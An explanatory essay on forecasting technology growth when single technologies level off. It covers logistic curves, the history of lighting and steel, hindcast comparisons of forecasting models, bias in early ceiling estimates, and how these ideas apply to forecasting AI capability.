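# Forecasting aggregate AI capability and service growth when single technologies level off

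## What is the difference between a technology's growth and a service's growth?

Technological forecasters try to estimate how good, cheap or common a technology will be at a future date. A single technology tends to improve or spread quickly for a while and then level off, but the service it provides often keeps getting better and cheaper for much longer because another technology takes over. Whether progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will continue is partly a question of whether other technologies will take over when current ones level off. Artificial light is a good first case because its record is longer and simpler than AI's.

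In the 1700s almost all artificial light in the United Kingdom came from candles. Whale oil and gas joined them in the 1800s and kerosene in the 1900s, and today all of it comes from electricity, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*. Light from any source can be measured in lumen-hours. A candle gives off 13 lumens, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, so burning one for an hour yields 13 lumen-hours. Each source became more efficient over time. Candles went from 28 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour of energy in 1700 to 80 in 1900, and gas went from 68 in 1800 to 880 in 1950. The average over all the lighting in use rose far more, from 30 in 1700 to about 25,000 in 2000. If Britons had used only candles, that average would have less than tripled by 1900, and if every household had owned the best gas lamp of 1950, it would have risen about 30-fold. It actually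 rose more than 800-fold, mostly because people switched from one source to another.

People often use "the growth of lighting" to refer to several different quantities. The gas lamp is a technology, while light is the service, which is what users want and is measured independently of the device. The lamp's lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour, plotted over time, form a performance curve, which shows how good or how cheap the technology is. The number of homes with gas lamps, plotted over time, forms a diffusion curve, which shows how widely people use it. An aggregate is the total or best available level of a service or capability across all the technologies that supply it. Substitution occurs when one technology replaces another in supplying the same service, and the new technology that takes over growth is called a successor.

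The economist William Nordhaus studied lighting because the service stays the same while the devices change. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), he built a price series for illumination and compared it with a traditional price index for light. The traditional index tracked the price of lighting goods rather than of the light they produce, and it overstated the rise in price since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

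Use of a service can also grow faster than performance, because people use more of a service as it becomes cheaper. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven centuries of energy services*, estimated that lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800. Use per person was 6,500 times greater, and total use was 25,000 times greater because the population had also grown. Income per person rose 15-fold over the same period.

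Light is unusually easy to compare across technologies. A flight and a sea voyage both carry a passenger across an ocean, but the BBC article points out that flying is a different service, faster and more convenient, so comparing fares is misleading. What counts as one technology is also a matter of choice. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* reports Nordhaus's figures, in which the electric filament bulb went from 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 to about 14 in 1990, and the compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 gave 68. These figures show steady improvement if electric light counts as one technology, but if filament and fluorescent bulbs count separately, they show one technology that improved about fivefold in a century and then a successor.

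### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time:

Q(t) = Q0 · exp(r·t)

Here Q0 is the starting amount, r is the growth rate, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The quantity doubles every 0.69/r years, so if r is 0.5 a year, it doubles about every 17 months. The formula has no term that slows this growth.

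An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Its symmetric case is the logistic curve, which the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised in 1838 to describe population growth. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis on forecasting the energy transition, gives it as:

Q(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

L is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The date t0 is the inflection point, where Q has reached half of L and the yearly gain peaks. The constant k sets the steepness. Long before t0, the term exp(−k(t − t0)) is very large, so the 1 added to it hardly matters, and the formula reduces to roughly L · exp(k(t − t0)), an exponential with growth rate k.

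This example compares a logistic curve, with a ceiling of 100, k of 0.5 a year and an inflection point in year 10, with the exponential that its early part resembles.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Logistic: gain over the previous two years | Logistic: growth over the previous two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 169% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 164% |
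| 6 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 7.2 | 151% |
| 8 | 26.9 | 36.8 | 15.0 | 126% |
| 10 | 50.0 | 100 | 23.1 | 86% |
| 12 | 73.1 | 272 | 23.1 | 46% |
| 14 | 88.1 | 739 | 15.0 | 20% |
| 16 | 95.3 | 2,009 | 7.2 | 8% |

In year 4 the two curves differ by 5%, which ordinary noise in the data would hide. By year 10 the exponential is twice as high as the other curve, and by year 16 it is 21 times as high.

Real adoption is often less symmetric than the plain logistic curve. Wagenvoort assembled 120 historical growth curves, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones, and found them systematically lopsided. The best-fitting variant has its inflection point at about 46% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the plain logistic. Tankwa, Vazquez Bassat and colleagues (2025), in *Technological progress at national level*, studied 27 technology datasets and judged the plain logistic a robust and simple model. The difference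 is small for explaining the idea, but it matters more for predicting a curve's ceiling from its early part.

### Levels, logarithms and growth rates

The level of a series is its actual value, such as 12, 27 or 50 lamps. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. The growth rate is the percentage change per period, which determines the slope of that line.

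The price of light shows how much the choice of scale matters. According to Our World in Data, a million lumen-hours cost around £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in 2000 prices. On a linear chart 20 centimetres tall, the line would be only 2 millimetres above zero once the price had fallen to £340, and the rest would look flat. But the fall from £340 to £2.15 is about 160-fold, compared with 100-fold for the fall from £34,000 to £340, so a logarithmic chart gives the later fall more height.

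Growth by a constant amount can also look like a slowdown. Suppose a town adds ten lamps every year. On a linear chart, the total is a straight line. But the growth rate falls from 100% in the year the town goes from 10 lamps to 20, to 10% in the year it goes from 100 to 110, so the same series flattens on a logarithmic chart.

On a logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is k(1 − Q/L), so it falls from the start. At a tenth of the ceiling, it has already lost a tenth of its initial value. The absolute gain, however, keeps rising until the inflection point. Between years 6 and 10 in the table, two-year growth drops from 151% to 86% while the two-year gain triples. Progress over those four years can correctly be described as slowing or speeding up, depending on which measure is used, and many disagreements over a "slowdown" are only about this choice of measure.

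### Six ways to misread a diffusion curve

Some people distrust S-curves because they have been used to make predictions that failed. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026), a working paper from Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, attributes these failures mostly to how people interpret the curves and less to the curves themselves. It groups the errors into six types: level, stage, object, purpose, interpretation and horizon.

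"Level" can mean the scale of measurement just described or the level of aggregation, and both cause problems for forecasters. Tankwa warns that levels, logs and growth rates imply different notions of speed and acceleration. Aggregation matters because a technology may have stopped spreading in the country that adopted it first while it is just starting to spread quickly elsewhere. A forecaster who fits a curve to the leading country alone will then estimate a ceiling for the world that is much too low.

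Stage is how much of the growth curve has already happened. According to Tankwa, curve fits are especially likely to be overconfident for technologies in their formative phase. The logistic formula shows why. If k stays at 0.5, the ceiling rises from 100 to 1,000 and the inflection point moves from year 10 to about year 14.6, the new curve stays within 5% of the old one up to year 4. Two forecasters with the same five years of data could disagree tenfold about the ceiling, and neither could prove the other wrong.

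The object is the thing counted, and confusions about it are the most common and the most harmful. Tankwa insists that cumulative stocks, annual additions, market shares and substitution processes are not interchangeable. Suppose the logistic column in the table is the number of gas lamps installed in a town, in hundreds, and the gain column is the number that fitters added. From years 10–12 to years 14–16, additions fall by 69%, which would feel like a collapse to a lamp maker, while the stock rises from 7,310 lamps to 9,530. Modis (2007) showed Microsoft in both ways, with raw quarterly revenue in one chart and the life cycle from an S-curve of cumulative revenue in the other. A running total of sales cannot fall, and it would still rise slightly even if quarterly revenue shrank almost to nothing.

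A technology's share of a service can fall while its use grows. If a town goes from 1,000 lamps, 600 of them gas, to 2,000 lamps, 900 of them gas, the share of gas drops from 60% to 45% while the number of gas lamps grows by half. A share also cannot exceed 100%, however much the total grows. Electricity now supplies all of Britain's lighting, so its share will stay flat, but this doesn't help predict how much light people will use next year. Substitution measures the new technology relative to the old one, so it can increase simply because use of the old one is shrinking.

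People make a mistake of purpose when they use a number for something it wasn't meant for. Wagenvoort distinguishes forecasts, which attach probabilities to future outcomes, from projections, which work out what would follow from stated assumptions, and scenarios, which are coherent stories about how the future might go. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes large sets of scenarios without assigning them likelihoods. A reader who takes the middle of such a set as the most probable outcome is mistaking the scenarios for a forecast.

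Treating the curve's shape as a cause is an error of interpretation. Tankwa regards S-curves as empirical regularities, not causal mechanisms or universal laws. Saying that candles declined because they had reached the top of their S-curve only restates the decline; the causes lie in physics, cost and demand. Events can also push a technology off its curve. Wagenvoort gives the example of the sudden adoption of remote-work tools during the COVID-19 pandemic, which nobody could have predicted from the 2019 data.

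Finally, forecasts become less certain over longer horizons. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how much energy solar panels will supply worldwide in 2050. Its median is about 85 petawatt-hours a year (one petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. Its 90% interval runs from 18 to 290, a 16-fold spread. Wagenvoort's thesis has almost the same median, about 80, and an interval from 13 to 470. The wide intervals are part of what makes these forecasts careful. Quoting the 85 alone, with the confidence suited to a forecast for next year, omits most of the result.

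### The same quantities in AI

A language model is a program that has learned the patterns of text and writes text in response to requests. Its training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Pretraining takes most of the compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Developers then refine the model in further stages, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A reasoning model is a language model that has had much more of this further training, so that it works through a problem step by step before it answers. It also uses more compute for each answer. Researchers compare models by scoring them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks.

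These stages are the closest parallel in AI to candles and gas, though a loose one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most gains came from larger training runs for about a decade, but more recently developers have gained more from further training and from extra compute at the time of use. Larger pretraining runs still improve models, so reasoning has added to pretraining, whereas gas and electricity replaced candles.

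In AI, capability is what the best systems can do, and service is how much useful output people obtain. The two differ and have different histories, as the efficiency of the best lamp and the light in the average house did. The filament bulb of 1883 was about ten times as efficient as an early town gas lamp, yet kerosene still entered British homes in the following century. For AI, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. AI also has no agreed unit of service equivalent to the lumen-hour for light. Benchmark scores, like market shares, cannot exceed 100%, so a score that levels off near that limit may reflect the test more than the model.

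Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. Forecasters must estimate how much the best available capability, and the useful output people get from it, will keep growing when each technique behind them may level off. The growth curves of current techniques are not enough for this estimate, because growth also depends on whether new techniques follow, how soon, and how much they add.

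## Why does a single technology stop improving?

A technology can level off because it is close to a physical or engineering limit, because research on it yields less than it used to, or because almost everyone who would use it already has it. The first two causes flatten its performance curve, and the third flattens its diffusion curve. Either curve can keep rising after the other has flattened.

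*The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) gives aircraft speed as an example of a limit. Engineers once assumed that aircraft would get faster more or less smoothly as engines became more powerful. But turbulence increases sharply near the speed of sound, and so does the power an aircraft needs. Faster flight was possible but too expensive. The supersonic airliner Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as slower jets and ran at a loss despite high fares. Some chemical processes have a stricter limit, because a given raw material can yield only so much of the product.

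Returns on research can fall even when nobody knows where the technology's limit is. Ayres reproduces figures from the consultant Richard Foster on rayon cord for tyres. The first $60 million of research raised the cord's performance by 800%, the next $15 million by 25% and the last $25 million by 5%. Those gains equal compound growth of about 3.7%, 1.5% and 0.2% per million dollars.

Such figures are scarce, as Ayres admits, because companies seldom publish what they spend on research. His other main example, the "cracking" of heavy oil into petrol, shows a less consistent trend. The Burton process of 1913 cost $92,000 to develop and doubled the petrol from each barrel. Three later processes cost about $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and their petrol was 22%, 35% and 25% better than the previous process's. Research became far more expensive after Burton, but the $11 million process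 gave slightly more improvement per dollar than the $7 million one.

A lack of new users can also indirectly slow improvements in performance. *Technology Evolution* (2012) models "technologically satisfied" consumers, who gain less from each successive improvement and so give companies less reason to make the next one.

### What the logistic equation assumes

The logistic curve is the solution to this differential equation:

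dQ/dt = kQ(1 − Q/L)

Here dQ/dt is the speed at which Q is growing, and L and k are the ceiling and steepness as before. The equation makes most sense for the spread of a product such as the smartphone, one of the examples in *Electricity in international comparison* (2025). Suppose Q people own a phone, and others buy one after seeing an owner use it. If nobody else had a phone yet, each owner would prompt k purchases a year, or kQ in total. But some of the people they meet already have one. If L people will ever buy a phone, the fraction of them still without one is 1 − Q/L, and only encounters with those people can lead to a sale.

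If the ceiling is 100 owners and k is 0.5 a year, ownership grows by 4.5 owners a year when there are 10 owners, 12.5 when there are 50, and 4.5 again when there are 90. Growth is slow at first because there are few owners to copy, and slow near the ceiling because few people are left to copy them.

To check whether the equation holds, a forecaster can plot the ratio of owners to future owners, Q/(L − Q), on a logarithmic scale. If it holds, the ratio grows exponentially throughout, so the plot is a straight line. *Electricity in international comparison* recommends this plot because people recognise a straight line more easily than an S. The check requires a value for L, which forecasters often don't have.

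The equation is incomplete even for diffusion. It gives no growth if nobody owns the product at the start, so the Bass model, a common alternative, adds people who buy on their own initiative. The equation also holds L fixed, but marketing, population growth or a related invention can start a new period of growth, according to *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026).

This reasoning does not apply to performance, because a lamp does not become more efficient through contact with other lamps. To use the equation for performance, a forecaster must separately argue that progress is proportional both to the level already reached and to the share of possible improvement that remains. Ayres describes two attempts from the 1960s, by Hartman and by Isenson, who modelled knowledge as growing through encounters between scientists. Simple versions of both models lead to the logistic equation. They give a reason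 for the early acceleration, but the upper limit is an assumption, and Ayres says only that it presumably depends on physical factors.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, pictured research differently and got a curve with no ceiling. In their simplest case, a technology has one part, whose cost lies between 0 and 1. Researchers try a new version with a random cost in that range and keep it only if it is cheaper. When the current cost is c, the chance of success is also c, and a success lowers the cost by c/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the approximate change per attempt:

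dc/dt ≈ −c²/2

As the cost c falls, improvements become both rarer and smaller. The average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), so it reaches a tenth of its starting value after 9 attempts, a hundredth after 99 and a thousandth after 999. Each attempt lowers the average cost by less than the one before, but the cost never levels off. If the total number of attempts doubles every year, the average cost roughly halves every year, so progress over time is steady and exponential. The model leaves out physical limits by letting the cost fall arbitrarily close to zero.

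Most technologies have many parts that affect one another, which slows progress. If every change affects three parts, then under the simplest assumptions the cost falls by only about 20% with each doubling of research attempts, and a tenfold reduction takes about a thousand times as many attempts. A 20% fall is also typical of real products, although the usual data compare cost with cumulative production rather than research attempts.

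Other models give different curves. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) treats invention as the recombination of existing ideas and derives exponential improvement. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reports that forecasters use S-curves, exponentials and experience curves, which relate cost to cumulative production. A forecaster who chooses a logistic curve for performance is therefore making a claim about causes and needs evidence for it.

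### Barriers and breakthroughs

Ayres tried to explain what limits a technology's performance and why those limits are sometimes overcome. He described a technology's life cycle as the period from one major breakthrough to the next major barrier, and steel is his clearest example.

Smelting iron ore into pig iron takes a furnace of about 1,100°C, which ironmakers had been able to reach since the late Middle Ages. But pig iron is brittle, and turning large quantities of it into steel takes more than 1,540°C. Raising a furnace from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was worth little because it didn't let anyone make anything important. Going from 1,500°C to 1,550°C was worth an enormous amount because it made large-scale steel production possible, and going on to 1,600°C was worth much less.

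The breakthrough came in the 1850s, when Henry Bessemer blew air through molten pig iron. Oxygen in the air burned off the carbon, and the heat this released took the iron past the threshold. Cheap steel then opened what Ayres calls new territory, including skyscrapers, suspension bridges, barbed wire and eventually mass-produced cars. Steelmaking also improved, for example through the Thomas–Gilchrist process, which could use high-phosphorus pig iron.

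Returns on research are high in this early period, and Ayres argues that they may even rise for a while, because each newcomer adds to a common stock of knowledge and measuring techniques. Later, the best ideas have been used, each further gain costs more, and progress slows as the technology approaches the next barrier. Bessemer knew that pure oxygen would work better than air, but nobody could produce it cheaply in bulk until the late 1920s, and steelmakers did not adopt an oxygen furnace until 1952.

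The oxygen furnace also illustrates Ayres's claim that experts can foresee many breakthroughs but not their timing. People who work in a field usually know what is holding it back, which explains why several of them often arrive at the same invention at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. The date is harder to predict because the missing piece often has to come from another field, and because people misjudge how difficult the problem is. After the hydrogen bomb quickly followed the atomic bomb, most scientists expected fusion power stations to be not much harder to build than fission ones, but the hot gas in a reactor turned out to be unstable in ways they had not known about. The transistor was easier to develop than expected, and a team of three did most of the work quickly and cheaply.

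Ayres allows for exceptions, such as X-rays, penicillin and lasers, which nobody was looking for. His account of why progress comes in bursts is persuasive, but he built it from cases whose outcomes he already knew. It gives no way to tell, during a slow period, whether the next breakthrough is five or fifty years away.

### Do performance records follow S-curves?

Ayres considered the S-curve a fairly good description of how innovations develop and spread. The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis were more sceptical. In *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004), they examined performance data for 23 technologies and asked whether the curve was a law or a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), they studied 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance tended to jump after long periods without improvement.

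In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) compared their "Step And Wait" forecasting model with eight others on 25 technologies from six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each year, the researchers recorded the best performance of any product on sale, using the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps. This gave them 804 technology-years, each being one technology observed for one year.

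The researchers then ran a hindcast, which tests forecasting methods on data that already exist. They fitted every model to each record without its last five years, then scored its predictions for those years. In the Step And Wait model, performance stays flat between jumps. One half of the model estimates the size of the next jump and the other half the wait before it, and both combine a technology's own history with that of the others. A second version of the test added explanatory variables, such as the year a technology was introduced and the number of rivals it had.

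| Model | Path it assumes | Median error, no explanatory variables | Median error, with explanatory variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Irregular steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | Irregular steps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | Irregular steps | 0.41 | 0.34 |
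| Exponential | Constant percentage growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Linear regression | Irregular | – | 0.55 |

Step And Wait had the lowest median error in both versions, but its lead depends on how error is measured. With explanatory variables, it was best or equal best for 10 of the 25 technologies, while the logistic curve was best for 5. When the researchers expressed errors as a percentage of performance, Step And Wait tied with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz models at 7%. Without explanatory variables, all the growth curves did worse than a forecast of no change.

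The size of the steps and the waits between them varied widely among technologies. By the model's estimates, filament bulbs improved by about 12% at a time, with nearly 20 years between steps. Magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months, and optical storage improved more than threefold after a wait of almost 11 years. Newer technologies generally had larger steps and shorter waits. Steps were smaller and waits longer where more technologies were competing, perhaps because the competing technologies shared a limited supply of money and researchers. Waits tended to be shorter for technologies that had already gone through many steps.

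The data may exaggerate how abrupt progress is. A record of the best product on sale stays flat between launches, even if laboratories are improving the technology every month. Sood and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed no minor improvements between steps. A series of steps can also follow an S-curve overall, with smaller steps near the top. The study is therefore better evidence against using a smooth S-curve for five-year forecasts than against the idea that technologies eventually level off.

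### Has a stalled technology finished?

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1987 Ayres wrote that chess computers were still clearly inferior, that their progress had slowed, and that nobody was still predicting when they would catch up. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Technologies often go years without improving and then improve again, so a stall is weak evidence that a technology has reached its ceiling. For 11 of the 25 technologies that Sood and colleagues studied, the average wait between steps was longer than the five-year test, which helps explain why predicting no change worked so well. After a stall, it is reasonable to expect little improvement over the next few years, but five flat years are not enough to write a technology off. Gas-discharge lamps and optical storage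 typically took much longer than that to improve again.

A long wait between improvements doesn't reliably predict a large improvement. In a raw comparison of all 25 technologies, Sood and colleagues found that those with longer past waits tended to have smaller improvements. Once they accounted for the other variables, technologies with longer past waits had larger improvements.

McNerney and colleagues show how a technology can stop improving for a while without hitting any barrier. In their model, a part that many others depend on is hard to improve because changing it usually makes something else worse. As the other parts get cheaper, that part comes to dominate the total cost, and progress almost stops. When a change to it finally succeeds, the cost can drop sharply. The same random search produces both the flat periods and the sudden drops, so progress resumes without any change in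 how the search works.

Some technologies stop improving because people give up on them. If companies believe that a technology is near the top of its S-curve, they may move their researchers to a rival, and the old technology will then level off regardless of its physical limits. In *Choosing Technology*, Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) ask why technologies should follow a regular S-curve if entrepreneurs' choices largely shape how they develop. Continued investment can postpone a technology's decline but may not prevent it. Liquid-crystal monitors overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but Sony kept investing in tubes, which regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001.

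Defenders of smooth long-term trends reply that such stalls depend on what counts as one technology. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) favours tracking the record performance of a whole field rather than that of individual companies, components or product generations. It cites Clayton Christensen, who found that individual components levelled off only at particular firms, and Rebecca Henderson, who found that optical lithography, a method of printing circuits on chips, levelled off only temporarily. Sood and colleagues used narrower definitions, counting filament bulbs, gas-discharge lamps and LEDs as separate technologies. A broader category, such as electric light, includes successive designs, so we cannot infer from its unbroken growth that any one design would have kept improving.

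Whether a technology appears to have stopped improving depends as much on the performance measure as on the boundary. In Ayres's figures for the last petrol-cracking process, petrol quality did not improve between 1942 and 1955, but output per hour of labour more than tripled. *Toward a new AI winter?* describes a plateau or marked slowdown in the clock frequency of computer chips and the speed at which they carry out a single sequence of instructions. Chip makers have since increased speed largely by designing chips to carry out many operations at once, which neither measure captures.

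The choice of horizontal axis can also make a plateau appear or disappear. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare plots survival times with early artificial hearts against cumulative laboratory-years rather than the date. Progress that slows per laboratory-year can remain steady per calendar year if the amount of research grows fast enough.

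## Can the ceiling be estimated before growth slows?

A forecaster who knows the ceiling L of a logistic curve can read the growth rate k from the slope of the straight-line plot of Q/(L − Q), and the inflection point from where the ratio passes 1. Usually, though, the forecaster is trying to estimate the ceiling, and early data provide very little information about it.

All three of these logistic curves describe a technology with 500 units in use and a k of 0.3 a year.

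| Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate now | Units in 2 years | Years until inflection point | Units in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 12.5% | 0.26 | 826 | 6.5 | 3,900 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.29 | 875 | 9.8 | 9,600 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.30 | 907 | 17.6 | 67,000 |

The only sign of the ceiling so far is a small drop in the growth rate from its initial 0.3. This drop is hard to detect if each yearly count is off by about 10%, and even two years later the curves differ by no more than the noise. In 20 years, though, the highest curve is 17 times the lowest. A forecast for only the next few years can extend the trend directly without estimating the ceiling, but a long-range forecast depends almost entirely on it. S-curves fitted to AI capability have the same problem.

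*Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) argues that a forecaster needs data from beyond the inflection point to estimate how long a technology will take to spread. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that S-curve fits become reliable when the curve is well advanced, but forecasts are most useful early on.

### Why early estimates are often too low

Wagenvoort used artificial data to measure the problem. The true curve had a ceiling of 10,000 and a k of 0.3, and each series contained 50 yearly observations with random noise, about 10% in the early years. Some series ended when the technology had reached 1% of its ceiling, others at later stages up to 95%. For each stage, Wagenvoort generated 10,000 series, fitted a curve to each and compared the estimated ceiling with the true one.

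Wagenvoort fitted the curve in two ways. The matched method finds the ceiling L that makes the logarithm of Q/(L − Q) closest to a straight line, and its noise assumptions match how the data were generated. Ordinary nonlinear least squares minimises the squared errors in the raw numbers, so it gives an error of 50 units the same weight whether the total is 100 or 500, although the noise in these data grows with the total.

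With 5% of the curve observed, the estimated ceilings were as follows, as multiples of the true ceiling:

| Method | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Matched method | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Ordinary nonlinear least squares | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |

More than three-quarters of the matched method's estimates were too low. The ordinary method's median estimate was more accurate, but the method is much less useful because a quarter of its estimates were at least 20 times too high. Those extreme values made its mean forecast far too high, even though its median forecast was too low.

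An error in the estimated ceiling also shifts the predicted inflection point. Early on the curve, the shift is approximately ln(estimated ceiling / true ceiling) / k years. The median forecast put the ceiling at 0.4 times its true value, which gives a shift of ln(0.4)/0.3, or about −3 years, so it had growth peaking in 7 years instead of 10. It still followed the true curve until the technology reached about 20% of its ceiling, which takes around five years from the 5% mark, so a check after three years would not have revealed the error.

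The bias lasted until 30–40% of the curve had been observed. This is before the inflection point of a logistic curve, so absolute growth is still rising, but the percentage growth rate has already dropped by 30–40%. A forecaster can therefore get a roughly unbiased estimate of the ceiling before absolute growth slows, but in these simulations only after percentage growth has slowed considerably. Measuring more often is a poor substitute for waiting, because using 100 observations instead of 50 made the early estimates less scattered, but the data still contained little information about the ceiling.

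Wagenvoort attributes the bias to the shape of S-curves and to seeing only the first part of them, and also found it with other curves and other kinds of noise. But when the noise multiplied the whole curve by a random factor, and Wagenvoort used a fitting method designed for that, 10% noise produced almost no bias. A comparable underestimate required 25% noise. Early on a curve, this kind of noise is nearly identical to the noise in the main simulations, so much of the bias in those simulations probably came from the fitting method. Early data generally contain little information about the ceiling, but the estimate will not always be 0.4 times the true value.

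Wagenvoort also offers the bias as a statistical explanation for Amara's law, the adage that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The simulations support the long-run claim much better than the short-run one. Underestimating the ceiling produces forecasts that are far too low in the long run. But short-run overestimates would require estimates of k to be too high, and the median estimate was within 1% of the true value. The adage is also about a technology's effects, which can change long after most people have adopted it.

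### Correcting the bias, and when this fails

Wagenvoort's correction uses a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model to see how far the fitting method tends to go wrong. It relies on k and the amount of noise coming out about right even when the ceiling doesn't. It has four steps:

1. Fit an S-curve to the real data.
2. Simulate many series with the estimated k and noise and an arbitrary ceiling, and cut them off at different stages.
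3. Fit curves to these series, and find the stage at which the estimated inflection point is as far away as it is in the real data.
4. Divide the real estimate of the ceiling by the average ratio of estimated to true ceiling at that stage, then re-estimate the other quantities.

If the simulated estimates average 0.4 times the true ceiling and the estimate from the real data is 4,000, the corrected ceiling is 10,000. The ceiling chosen for the simulations makes no difference as long as the noise is proportional. If the ceiling and every observation double, the estimate also doubles, so the ratio of the estimate to the true ceiling stays the same.

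In the simulations with 5% of the curve observed, the correction divided each estimate by 0.4, which moved the median from 0.4 times the true ceiling to about the true ceiling. The division also magnified random errors, so the middle half of the estimates covered a wider range than before, from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true ceiling.

The correction doesn't work if the noise has a fixed size, such as 100 units regardless of the total. The bias then depends on the true ceiling, so a forecaster would need to know the ceiling already to simulate the right data. The correction also works poorly when the noise is large. With twice as much noise and 1–5% of the curve observed, the corrected median was only 0.3–0.8 times the true ceiling. When Wagenvoort supplied the true k and noise instead of estimates, the correction worked well, so the errors came from estimating k and the noise.

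Real data are often noisier than the main simulations, which used a noise level of 0.1. Wagenvoort considers the correction unsuited to levels around 0.5. The estimated level is 0.52 for solar capacity and 0.42 for electric cars' share of new sales, a series with only 15 yearly observations. Wagenvoort still applied the correction to both as a demonstration, and projected that electric cars would go from about 20% of sales in 2024 to about 70% in 2030. A change in policy could make either projection wrong, even if the correction works well.

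Outside knowledge of the ceiling can help more than a statistical correction. If a forecaster knows the right ceiling, the matched method gives roughly unbiased estimates of everything else. Solar capacity has no obvious limit, but a share of sales cannot exceed 100%, which rules out most of the ceilings a forecaster would otherwise have to consider.

### Using the history of other technologies

The growth of earlier technologies is another source of outside knowledge. Wagenvoort and colleagues used their 120 mature technologies to build a Bayesian forecasting method, which starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, called a prior, and updates it with data. Their priors for the growth rate and the noise reflect the range of values seen in past technologies. The method gives a distribution of possible ceilings, and of the growth paths that lead to them, rather than a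 single ceiling.

They also assume that every technology follows the same asymmetric curve. Its growth rate at any moment is

k(1 − (Q/L)^(2/3))

compared with k(1 − Q/L) for the logistic. A technology at 5% of its ceiling has lost about 14% of its initial growth rate on this curve, but only 5% on the logistic. Growth therefore starts to slow visibly earlier, which should make the ceiling easier to estimate if the curve is right. If it's wrong, the estimate can be far off. A 14% drop in the growth rate implies a ceiling about 7 times the current level on the logistic curve and 20 times on the asymmetric one.

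In the version of the study in Wagenvoort's thesis, the researchers narrowed 1,362 time series down to the 120. After they rescaled each series to have the same ceiling, speed and timing, the common curve explained 93% of the variation. This is good evidence that mature technologies have similarly shaped histories. It doesn't show that their ceilings were predictable, because the researchers estimated each ceiling from a nearly complete curve.

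The hindcasts are a better test. The researchers gave the method only the data from before a technology reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its eventual ceiling, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. For the 68 technologies with enough data at the 5% point, the typical forecast was within a factor of two of the actual level, even decades and in some cases up to 100 years ahead. The plain logistic curve was somewhat less accurate. The Gompertz curve, another asymmetric S-curve, did slightly better over short horizons, but its long-run forecasts were much too low and too confident.

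The method's probabilities were also reasonably accurate, except that the actual values exceeded the upper end of its range too often, so the researchers widened the range. They based the widening, the priors and the curve's shape partly on the same 120 technologies, so the hindcasts were not a completely independent test.

A factor of two is impressive for such early forecasts, but it is a median error, so about half the forecasts were worse. The database contains only technologies that reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, so it leaves out those that failed early and may leave out recent ones that spread slowly. The researchers knew when each technology had reached 5% of its ceiling only because they had seen the rest of its curve, whereas someone forecasting a new technology doesn't know whether it is at 5% or 0.5%.

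According to the thesis, solar power is probably at 0.3–14% of its eventual ceiling, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 7 to over 300 times the current level. Wind power is at 12–63%, which puts its ceiling at 1.6 to 8 times the current level. The range for wind's ceiling is narrower because wind's growth has started to slow, whereas solar's is still hard to distinguish from a noisy exponential.

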